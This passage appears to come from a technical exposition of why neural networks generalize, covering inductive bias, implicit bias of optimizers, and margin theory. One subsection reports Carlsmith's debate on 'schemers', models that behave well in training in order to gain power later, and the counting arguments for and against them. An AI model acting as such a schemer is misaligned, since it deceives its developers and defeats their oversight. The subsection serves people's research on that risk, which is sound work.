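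Transformers for images drop most of these restrictions. They cut a picture into patches and learn from data which patches to combine. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) compared them with convolutional networks. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the transformers scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size. After pretraining on 14 million to 300 million pictures, they matched or beat the convolutional networks. The paper concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith et al., 2023) later reported that convolutional networks pretrained on about 4 billion pictures performed about as well as transformers trained with comparable computing power. Convolution reduced the amount of data needed when data were scarce, without becoming a handicap when they were plentiful.

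With enough data, a network can also learn the symmetry that convolution imposes. Wilson cites a 2023 finding by Gruver and colleagues that trained vision transformers can be more translation-equivariant than convolutional networks. This is possible because convolutional networks in practice also reduce the resolution of their feature maps, so a small shift in the image can change the output.

Designers can also choose something between a restricted network and a flexible one. Finzi and colleagues' "residual pathway priors" (2021) combine the two and penalize use of the flexible part. For molecules, whose properties do not change under rotation, Wilson reports that this soft preference worked as well as building the symmetry in. When the data had only an approximate symmetry, or none, it did much better than the strict version.

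### The optimizer

The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, affects which fit training reaches even when the architecture is fixed. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys this "implicit bias", a preference that the training algorithm produces without an explicit penalty. The simplest case is the previous section's regression with more features than examples. A short proof shows why gradient descent from zero ends at the smallest weights that fit the data.

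Let the model's prediction be w·x, the weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. The gradient of the loss is

Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

In a linear model, the gradient of the loss is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a number. Every step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient, so if the weights start at zero, they always remain a linear combination of the training inputs, which means they stay in the span of the inputs.

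Suppose training converges to an exact fit w*, and let v be any other exact fit. Both make the same predictions on the training inputs, so (v − w*)·xᵢ = 0 for each of them. The difference v − w* is therefore perpendicular to every training input, and also to w*, which is a combination of them. By Pythagoras' theorem,

|v|² = |w*|² + |v − w*|²

so every other fit has a larger norm than w*.

With a single training example, x = (1, 2) and y = 5, every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits exactly. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), halving the error at each step, and converges to (1, 2). The weights (5, 0) fit just as well, but their squared norm is 25 instead of 5. On the new input (1, 0), the weights (1, 2) give a prediction of 1, while (5, 0) give 5.

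Adam, an optimizer very common in deep learning, would reach a different fit from the same data, model and starting point. It rescales each weight's steps according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. In this example, the second weight's gradient is always twice the first's, so rescaling makes both weights move by the same amount, and training ends at about (1.67, 1.67).

For classifiers, gradient descent similarly tends toward large margins. The proof for regression does not apply to deep networks, because their layers change together and the gradient is no longer a combination of fixed inputs. Vardi concludes that theoretical understanding of generalization in deep learning is still limited despite much research.

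### Pretraining and data

In general, gradient descent reaches the exact fit nearest to its starting point. In the example above, starting from (4, −2), it ends at (5, 0), because each step still moves along the direction (1, 2).

This is a simple model of pretraining, in which developers train a network on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it on a smaller one. In the linear case, fine-tuning changes only what the new examples require and otherwise preserves the pretrained model's predictions. The pretraining data therefore become part of the inductive bias of fine-tuning.

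Training data can also break a tie that inductive bias would otherwise settle. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and the network learned to go right. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to correct this. The network's bias still mattered, because some stranger rule could also have matched the few altered episodes, but the bias now favoured the intended rule.

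### Networks drawn at random

Architecture and optimizer normally act together, which makes it hard to know how much each contributes to inductive bias. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues replaced the optimizer with a "guess and check" procedure, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network fits the training set. On small training sets, these networks did about as well on test data as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

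The result supported the volume hypothesis, the idea that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more space than those that generalize badly. Almost any search would therefore find a good one.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found a flaw in Chiang and colleagues' comparison of SGD with random sampling. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large weights, drawn between −1 and 1. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once the network classifies every training example correctly, and SGD practically stops there. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 7, using 16 training examples. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on test data, against 82.8% for random sampling. With a standard initialization, SGD reached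 96.3%. Random sampling did not improve, because rescaling the weights of these networks does not change their predictions.

They also found that widening networks helped SGD but hardly affected random sampling, so they attributed the benefit of width to the optimizer. Extra depth hurt both about equally, which suggested that the architecture caused the harm.

Guess and check works only for tiny datasets, because the chance of fitting every example by luck falls exponentially as examples are added. Pakman and colleagues got up to 600 examples by borrowing the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the possible networks, changing a few weights at a time, and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The amount of avoidance needed to make all combinations equally frequent shows how many networks have each one.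 The method requires weights that are all +1 or −1, and the longest run took 645 hours. For their smallest network, these are the test accuracies in per cent of typical random fits and of gradient descent on the whole training set:

| Training examples | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
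| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's advantage shrinks as the data grow. They use this to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger datasets and often found typical fitting networks as good as trained ones. For digits, the accuracy gap does shrink, from 30 percentage points to 14, but accuracies get closer together anyway as they approach 100%. Random fits of the digits made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by this measure the advantage grew. The ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4 for clothing, and it also fell for digits when random fits were compared with SGD. Overall, the evidence weakly supports their conclusion but does not establish it.

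The effects of width and depth are also unclear. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) prove that in matrix factorization, a simple stand-in for neural networks, random sampling generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, width made little difference to random sampling and depth hurt it. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, width helped and depth had mixed effects. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the bias comes from the optimizer without specifying the network and the amount of data.

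### A preference for simple functions

Randomly drawn networks generalize worse than well-trained ones, but much better than chance. Mitchell argued that a learner choosing evenly among all rules that fit the training data would do no better than chance. Random weights must therefore favour some rules over others.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this bias toward simple functions in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied functions that give a yes or no for each combination of seven binary inputs. There are 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. Functions whose strings compress well came up far more often than others, and a function's probability fell roughly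 exponentially with its complexity.

The researchers then weakened the networks' preference for simple functions to see whether generalization would suffer. They did this by drawing the initial weights of tanh networks from a wider distribution, which makes complex functions more likely. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. When the true function was simple, networks with the weaker preference did much worse. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly. A learner that chose uniformly at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance, as Mitchell's argument implies.

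The preference for simple functions has to be very strong, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ. In the ordinary network, the probability of each function falls at about the rate 2⁻ᴷ, so the two effects cancel and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any given level of complexity. In the altered network, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that the network nearly always produced one.

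In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove that this kind of preference can be enough for generalization without help from the optimizer. Their argument builds on earlier work by Buzaglo and colleagues and rests mainly on counting weight settings. Suppose a share p of all settings computes the correct function. A setting with test error above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). On average, then, settings that fit the examples but have test error above ε make up less than e^(−εn) of all settings. Once εn is well above ln(1/p), the correct settings outnumber them, and a setting chosen at random from those that fit probably has test error below ε. The required number of examples depends on ln(1/p), which replaces ln|H| in the finite-class bound.

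The share p is large when a small network is enough. Suppose a network of width w is enough and the actual network has width W and depth D. To reproduce the small network inside the large one, only the weights leading into w units of each layer need particular values, about wWD in total. The other units can have any incoming weights, as long as the weights from them to the w units are zero. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, this constrains about 1% of the weights. Continuous weights must also stay within a narrow range of their target values, which adds a factor of d, the small network's depth. The error is then at most about wdWD/n, leaving out constants and logarithms.

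The theorem is better as an explanation than as a guarantee. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the bound is vacuous below 100,000 examples, even before the omitted factors are included. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the guaranteed error is around Wε, so one wrong label in a thousand makes the bound vacuous for this network. The theorem also assumes that a small network can explain the data, and does not show that this is true of photographs or text.

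### Does the term explain anything?

One might object that "inductive bias" only renames the puzzle of why networks generalize. Saying that they generalize because their bias suits the data explains nothing if the only evidence that it suits the data is that they generalize. The formal definition allows this circularity. Any learner's answers follow from the data together with the assumption that those answers are correct, so even a terrible learner has an inductive bias.

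Related terms can also be circular. Pakman and colleagues call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation of generalization, because whether a network generalizes depends on data outside the training set. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems will deceive their developers, Carlsmith (2023) warns of "trivial simplicity", where "simpler" just means "more likely beforehand" and Occam's razor becomes true by definition.

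Researchers can use inductive bias to make predictions when they can specify a bias without looking at test results and derive from it when the learner will fail. The minimum-norm result makes this fully possible for linear regression because it gives the final weights in advance. Convolution also leads to a testable prediction. If someone scrambles the pixels of every picture in the same way, a convolutional network should lose its advantage over a fully connected network, which should do as well as before because its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours.

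Mingard and colleagues come closest to this for deep networks. They measured the preference in untrained networks, altered it, and found that the change hurt performance on simple targets, as expected. By combining the measured preference with an estimate of how likely each function is to fit the training data, they also accurately predicted which functions SGD would reach. But these functions were defined on only 128 possible inputs, so each could be written out in full, which can't be done for a language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead estimate how much of the weight space lies around a trained network and behaves like it, which at least makes the volume hypothesis testable.

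Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why large networks generalize at all from that of how to improve a network that already does. The preference for simplicity they describe addresses the first question. Engineers mostly face the second, and for them "inductive bias" often means a specific design choice, such as weight sharing, whose value they can check on held-out data.

### Counting arguments and deceptive models

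One dispute about AI deception depends on inductive bias but doesn't use any bound. Carlsmith considers "schemers", models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, whereas sincere good behaviour requires fairly specific goals. The "strict" counting argument concludes that training will probably produce a schemer, because more of the possible models are schemers. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, which concludes only that the possibility is worth taking seriously because there are many ways to end up with a schemer. He puts the probability of getting one at about 25%.

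Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning implies networks always overfit. About 10^430,096,561 functions agree with 992 training problems in four-digit addition, and practically all of them get other sums wrong, yet trained networks learn to add. They think the hazy version of the counting argument fails too, and put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

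The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and others answered that one should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. Many more of these implement a simple function than a complex one, so counting them predicts generalization, as Madhow and Wang later proved for random networks. This count might still favour schemers if their goals are simpler to encode.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives counting arguments some weight but notes that their result depends on what one counts. For example, a "random" chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle with probability 1/4, 1/3 or 1/2, depending on how one draws the chord.

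Belrose and Pope's parody refutes the argument that counts functions, but it leaves open the argument that counts weight settings. Settling that would require knowing how much of the weight space schemers occupy and how far gradient descent departs from random sampling.

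## Margins

Gradient descent tends to produce classifiers with a wide margin, which is the gap between the training examples and the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. Few inductive biases in deep learning have such an exact description. Researchers were using the margin before the VC dimension was introduced.

### Distance from the boundary

A linear classifier computes a score w·x and answers +1 or −1 according to its sign. If y is the correct label, y(w·x) is positive exactly when the answer is right. The size of the score means little, because doubling every weight doubles the score but changes no answer. Dividing by the length of w removes this freedom:

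margin of (x, y) = y(w·x) / |w|

The margin of a correctly classified example x is its distance from the decision boundary. If a linear classifier has weights w = (3, 4), the positive example x = (2, 1) has a score of 10 and a margin of 2. Changing w to (30, 40) raises the score to 100 but leaves the margin at 2. The margin of a dataset is the smallest margin of any example in it. This still depends on the units of the inputs, so theorems compare it with R, the length of the longest input.

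The perceptron, a learning machine from the 1950s, shows why this distance matters. It starts with all weights at zero and takes the examples one at a time. When it gets one wrong, or its score is zero, it adds yx to the weights. In 1962, Novikoff proved a limit on the number of these updates when some vector u of length 1 separates the data with margin γ, so that y(u·x) ≥ γ for every example.

- Each mistake increases u·w by y(u·x), which is at least γ. After k mistakes, u·w is at least kγ.
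- Each mistake changes |w|² by 2y(w·x) + |x|². The first term is zero or negative because the answer was wrong, so after k mistakes |w|² is at most kR².

Since u has length 1, u·w cannot exceed |w|. Therefore kγ ≤ R√k, which gives

k ≤ (R/γ)²

With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, regardless of how many coordinates the inputs have. This bound holds even if the examples are not a random sample.

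The theorem also limits test error if the photographs are a random sample. If the perceptron goes through 50,000 of them once, classifying each before using it to update the weights, it makes at most 100 mistakes. A classifier picked at random from the successive versions then has an expected test error of at most 100/50,000, or 0.2%. For flat boundaries in the same 3,072 dimensions, the VC inequality gave a useless bound of 1.5. The improvement comes entirely from the assumption about the margin, which is surely false for cats in raw pixels.

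### The margin as an objective

The perceptron stops at any boundary that separates the data. Vapnik proposed looking for the one with the largest margin, an idea that led to "optimal margin classifiers" with Boser and Guyon and then to support vector machines with Cortes. Because the length of w is arbitrary, one can require the smallest value of y(w·x) to be 1. The margin is then 1/|w|, and the largest margin belongs to the shortest w:

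minimize |w|² subject to y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every training example

This is a convex problem, so a computer can reliably find its single solution. Suppose the positive examples are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and the negative examples are their mirror images through the origin. The weights (1, 0) classify all four correctly with a margin of 0.5, while the solution, (0.5, 0.5), has a margin of about 1.41. The solution is always a combination of the examples that lie exactly at the margin, called "support vectors", and the other examples could move a little without changing it.

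Novikoff's theorem also explains why a large margin could replace a small number of dimensions. Suppose classifiers with margin γ could label k points, each of length at most R, in every possible way. An opponent could then present the points to a perceptron one by one and always declare its answer wrong, forcing k mistakes. The theorem limits mistakes to (R/γ)², so k can be no larger. This limit acts as a VC dimension that does not depend on the number of coordinates. A rigorous bound takes more work because the margin is known only after seeing the data. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues proved such bounds in the 1990s.

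This made it reasonable to map inputs into very high-dimensional spaces, as support vector machines do through kernels. Real data are rarely perfectly separable, so the usual "soft-margin" version lets examples violate the constraint but adds a penalty for each violation. Users normally set the size of the penalty by cross-validation rather than from a bound.

### The boosting dispute

Boosting provided a test of the theory on a method that wasn't designed around margins. AdaBoost, the main boosting algorithm, trains a series of simple classifiers, such as small decision trees. After each round it gives more weight to the examples that the latest classifier got wrong, and at the end it combines all the classifiers by weighted vote. An early bound by AdaBoost's inventors, Freund and Schapire, grew like √(Td/m), where T is the number of rounds, d is the VC dimension of the base classifiers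 and m is the number of examples. Because the bound increased with T, it implied that long runs would overfit.

Adding rounds of boosting usually didn't raise test error. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) describes a run on images of letters. A single decision tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds of boosting, training error was zero and test error was 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, the combined classifier had over two million tree nodes, and its test error had fallen to 3.1%.

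Their explanation was that the vote kept getting more decisive. They defined an example's margin as the share of the vote for the correct label minus the largest share for any wrong one. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did. With two labels, their bound states that for every threshold θ, with high probability,

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most θ + Õ( √( d / (mθ²) ) )

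where Õ hides constants and logarithms. The number of rounds does not appear. To see why, take an example with margin 0.5 and draw 37 trees at random from the vote, each with probability equal to its voting weight. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of the 37 gives the same answer as the full vote with probability above 99%. If margins are large, then, a vote of 1,000 trees behaves almost like a vote of a few dozen, and the proof applies the union bound to these smaller votes. Schapire and colleagues concede that the bound is too loose for quantitative predictions and offer it as a qualitative explanation of the error curves.

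Breiman tested the margin explanation in 1999 with arc-gv, an algorithm that differs from AdaBoost only in how it sets the voting weights, which it chooses to increase the smallest margin in the training set. Arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost but did worse on test data in almost every case. Breiman also had a bound based on the minimum margin alone, which was tighter than the one from Schapire and colleagues but gave arc-gv a better guarantee than AdaBoost.

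Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (2006), using 500 rounds and trees of exactly 16 leaves. The table gives errors as percentages and depth as the longest path from root to leaf, averaged over trees.

| Dataset | Error, AdaBoost | Error, arc-gv | Minimum margin, AdaBoost | Minimum margin, arc-gv | Depth, AdaBoost | Depth, arc-gv |
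|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 | 3.04 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 | 7.69 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 | 2.38 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
| Gene splicing | 3.18 | 3.45 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Breiman's result held up, but tree depth may explain it. Breiman had fixed the number of leaves to keep the trees equally complex, but arc-gv chose deeper trees, and there are many more deep trees with 16 leaves than shallow ones. This raises d in the bound. The individual arc-gv trees also had larger gaps between training and test error.

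Reyzin and Schapire then switched to decision stumps, trees with a single question, which are all equally complex. Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five datasets, but its average margins were 0.05 to 0.14, against 0.20 to 0.36 for AdaBoost. It had raised the smallest margins by lowering most of the others. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four datasets, by at most 0.7 points. These results are consistent with the bound, since it depends on the whole distribution of margins.

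Reyzin and Schapire's defence of the margin theory is good but incomplete. On the digits 1 and 7, arc-gv made almost twice as many errors as AdaBoost with trees that were hardly any deeper. A theory that allows explanations based on the minimum margin, the distribution of margins or the complexity of the trees is also harder to refute than the one Breiman tested. To their credit, Reyzin and Schapire say it would count against them if arc-gv got higher margins throughout with a base classifier of fixed complexity and still did worse, but they had not found such a case.

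Theorists responded with better bounds. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues proved a sharper bound than Breiman's that depends on a different point in the margin distribution. They concluded that the minimum margin may not be crucial. *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010) improved on both original bounds using the same quantities as Schapire and colleagues. Refinements have continued, for instance in *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025).

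### Margins in deep networks

A network for several categories produces one output for each, and its margin on an example is the correct output minus the largest of the others. Scaling is harder than in the linear case because every layer can stretch the signal. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, measure the stretch with the spectral norm ‖A‖, the largest factor by which a matrix A can lengthen a vector. For a network with weight matrices A₁ to A_L and the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, they define the spectral complexity

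R_A = (‖A₁‖ · ‖A₂‖ · … · ‖A_L‖) · ( Σᵢ (‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖_rows / ‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

Here ‖·‖_rows is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's rows, and the Mᵢ are reference matrices chosen before seeing the data, often zero. The first factor limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. The second grows as the weights move away from the reference. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every threshold γ satisfy

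test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + Õ( ‖X‖ R_A ln W / (γn) + √( ln(1/δ) / n ) )

where W is the largest width in the network, counting the input, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the inputs' squared lengths. In words, a network generalizes if it separates most training examples by a gap that is large compared with the amount its layers could stretch any difference. Multiplying a layer by 10 multiplies both γ and R_A by 10 when the reference is zero, so the bound stays the same. Without this normalization there would be no valid bound at all, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains, since anyone could enlarge the margin by enlarging the weights.

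The bound no longer includes the number of parameters, but the product of norms can make it very large. Suppose each of ten layers can double the length of a vector, the inputs have length 1, and n is 50,000. The product is 1,024, and with zero references the second factor is at least about 32. Even without the hidden factors, the margin must exceed about 145 before the bound drops below 1.

Bartlett and colleagues therefore used the formula mainly to compare networks. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones. The raw margins looked similar, but once divided by the spectral complexity, the margins for true labels were clearly larger. Normalized margins were larger still for MNIST, an easier task. So this measure distinguishes true labels from random ones, which the VC dimension does not, although Nagarajan and Kolter later found that the bound grows with the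 size of the training set. Hardt and Recht say that the measure correlates somewhat with generalization in some cases, but see no reason to believe it is the "right" one.

### How well margins predict the gap

In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018), Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues tried to predict the gap as accurately as possible instead of proving a bound on it. The exact distance to a deep network's decision boundary is too hard to compute, so they approximated it by dividing the difference between two outputs by the length of the gradient of that difference. They did this at the input and at three hidden layers, and rescaled each result by the spread of that layer's activations. Five summary statistics per layer, such as the median and quartiles, gave 20 numbers for each network. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the gap from the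 logarithms of these numbers.

The table shows what share of the variation in the gap the formula explained, adjusted for the number of inputs, and what share it explained for networks not used to fit it.

| Networks | Number | Fitted networks | Left-out networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

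For the convolutional networks, the spectrally normalized margins of Bartlett and colleagues explained 0.73 of the variance. Part of the difference came from using 20 numbers instead of five, but the best four of the 20 still explained 0.89. The hidden layers mattered most for the residual networks on CIFAR-10, where the best single layer explained only 0.44.

These figures are impressive for a quantity computed from training data alone, but the formula has to be fitted to networks whose test errors are already known. The networks were also deliberately varied: some were trained with 20% of the labels corrupted or with very strong regularization. Such large differences are easier to predict than those between two sensible designs.

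A larger study got a very different result for the spectral bound. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, varying seven settings that included width, depth, batch size and learning rate, and compared more than 40 measures. A bound based on the product of spectral norms, similar to that of Bartlett and colleagues, had a strong negative correlation with generalization, so networks with a larger bound tended to generalize better. A measure can therefore distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones and still mislead an engineer choosing between networks trained on the same true labels.

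### Accompanying low error and causing it

The claim that large margins accompany low error means that, among the networks people train, those with larger margins tend to do better on new data. This can be true even if large margins don't cause low error, that is, even if enlarging a network's margins while leaving everything else alone wouldn't lower its test error. As Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues point out, a setting such as batch size might change both the margin and the error, with no direct link between them.

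In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) tested whether margins causally affect generalization by controlling them directly. They scaled all inputs to the same norm, reset each layer's norm after every training step, and used a loss that pulls the correct output to a chosen value α. When training succeeds, this fixes the normalized margin of every training example.

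Researchers trained two networks on 1,000 handwritten digits each, one with true labels and one with random labels. When the weights were unconstrained, normalized margins were larger for the true labels, as Bartlett and colleagues had found. The researchers then constrained the weights and set α, which controls the margin, to 1 for the true labels and 100 for the random ones. The network with random labels then had much larger margins but only 10% test accuracy, against 81% for the other. They also produced pairs of networks with nearly identical margins but clearly different test accuracy by making one network in each pair also fit 1,000 randomly labelled digits.

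The experiments don't contradict the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. A valid bound for the network with random labels must be at least about 90%, and the bound for the other network is even higher, so both are useless in practice. But the experiments refute the idea that normalized margin alone determines how well a network generalizes.

Farhang and colleagues also found that, in a standard training set-up with true labels, test performance closely followed the margin they imposed. Averaging the predictions of many networks with small margins also lowered the error, which suggests that a small margin makes a network's predictions depend more on chance. The evidence therefore supports a causal effect of margin on test performance in ordinary conditions, though other factors can easily outweigh it.

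### Gradient descent finds large margins unasked

The best-established result about margins in deep learning is not a generalization bound. It concerns the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x))), which is standard for classifiers. On separable data this loss has no minimum, because longer weights always reduce it further. The weights therefore grow forever, and only their direction can settle down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps

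w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the solution of the support vector machine problem above and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. Nothing in the training objective mentions a margin, and the final direction does not depend on the starting point, unlike the minimum-norm solution in regression.

This happens because each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by roughly e^(−s), where s is its score y(w·x). The factor for an example with a score of 10 is about 22,000 times as large as for one with a score of 20. As the weights grow, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the smallest scores, so w becomes a combination of support vectors. The same factor explains the logarithmic growth, since a score that increases at the rate e^(−s) grows like ln t.

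The margin converges slowly to its best value. After t steps, the loss falls like 1/t, but the shortfall from the best margin falls only like 1/ln t, so halving that shortfall requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) credits Ji and Telgarsky with a faster rate of 1/t, using aggressive step sizes.

This affects how one should read a training run. Some held-out examples will stay on the wrong side of the boundary, and as the weights grow, the network becomes ever more confident about them. The held-out loss then rises even if fewer answers are wrong. Soudry and colleagues show this for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

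| Passes over the data | 50 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |

Someone watching the loss would diagnose overfitting and stop training early, so Soudry and colleagues advise watching the error rate instead. But most of the improvement came while the training error was still falling. The gain after 400 passes was only 0.2 points, which may be due to chance.

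*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theory to deep networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. The normalized margin is the smallest margin in the training set divided by |θ|^L, where θ is the vector of all the weights. Lyu and Li prove that once the loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes infinitely small steps. Any direction in which the weights settle satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for a maximum margin, but a deep network may have many such directions, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the weights settle in the one with the largest margin.

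These theorems describe training, not test error. They also apply to a network that has memorized random labels, since its training data are separable too. Gradient descent enlarges the margin there as well, yet the network's predictions on new data are no better than chance. Explaining why networks generalize therefore also requires explaining why real data allow margins large enough to matter.

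### Which margin an optimizer maximizes

Dividing by other norms of w instead of its Euclidean length gives other margins. The voting margin in boosting, for instance, divides by the sum of the weights. Optimizers differ in which of these margins they maximize. For a single positive example, (2, 1), the Euclidean margin is largest when the weights point in the direction (2, 1). If the definition divides by the largest weight instead, the best direction is (1, 1). The first classifier labels a new input such as (1, −1.5) positive, and the second labels it negative.

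Gradient descent ends at (2, 1), while Adam's rescaled steps lead towards equal weights, (1, 1), as they did in regression. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam maximizes this max-norm margin in linear classification when each step uses the whole training set and Adam's stability constant is zero. In practice the constant is positive to prevent division by zero, and PyTorch's default is 10⁻⁸. Once the gradients are much smaller than the constant, the rescaling stops working and Adam behaves like gradient descent.

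*On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that if the step size falls like 1/√t, the updates start to behave differently after about (ln(1/ε))² steps, where ε is Adam's constant. For ε = 10⁻⁸ that is about 340 steps, up to a constant factor. At that point the classifier still nearly maximizes the max-norm margin. Getting close to the best Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows like a power of 1/ε, so a training run could easily end first. Depending on the data, the late change of direction can lower or raise test error, which is further evidence that a larger margin is not a reason to prefer a classifier unless the norm is specified.

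Batch size can also change which solution Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, reaches the Euclidean solution instead of the max-norm one. Signum, which uses only the sign of each averaged gradient, reaches the max-norm solution at any batch size.

Muon, a newer optimizer for training language models, replaces the gradient of each layer's weight matrix with a matrix that has the same singular directions but stretches all of them equally. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) shows that Muon maximizes the margin relative to the spectral norm when this matrix is computed exactly. The exact calculation is slow, so implementations approximate it with five steps of a polynomial formula and add a small constant, as Adam does. *From Spectral to Frobenius*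 (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that with a fixed number of steps and a positive constant, Muon ends up maximizing the margin relative to the ordinary Euclidean norm of the matrix entries. For tiny gradients the polynomial is almost a straight line, so the update is nearly a multiple of the gradient. Without the constant, the approximate version can settle on a direction that maximizes neither margin.

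| Optimizer, linear classification | Margin it maximizes in the long run |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean |
| Adam, whole training set, constant zero | Max-norm |
| Adam, whole training set, positive constant | Max-norm at first, Euclidean much later |
| Adam, one example per step | Depends on the data |
| Signum | Max-norm |
| Muon, exact | Spectral |
| Muon, as implemented | Euclidean (Frobenius) |

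The proof by Wu and colleagues, which supports the last row, requires a step size that shrinks in proportion to the constant. With the default settings and inputs of length 1, the step size must be less than 10⁻⁹, far smaller than those ordinarily used, so the theorem may have little bearing on real training runs with Muon. For deep networks, *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the approach of Lyu and Li. If training with a decaying step size settles on a direction under Muon, Signum or gradient descent with momentum, that direction meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin in the optimizer's own norm.

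### Margins that designers choose

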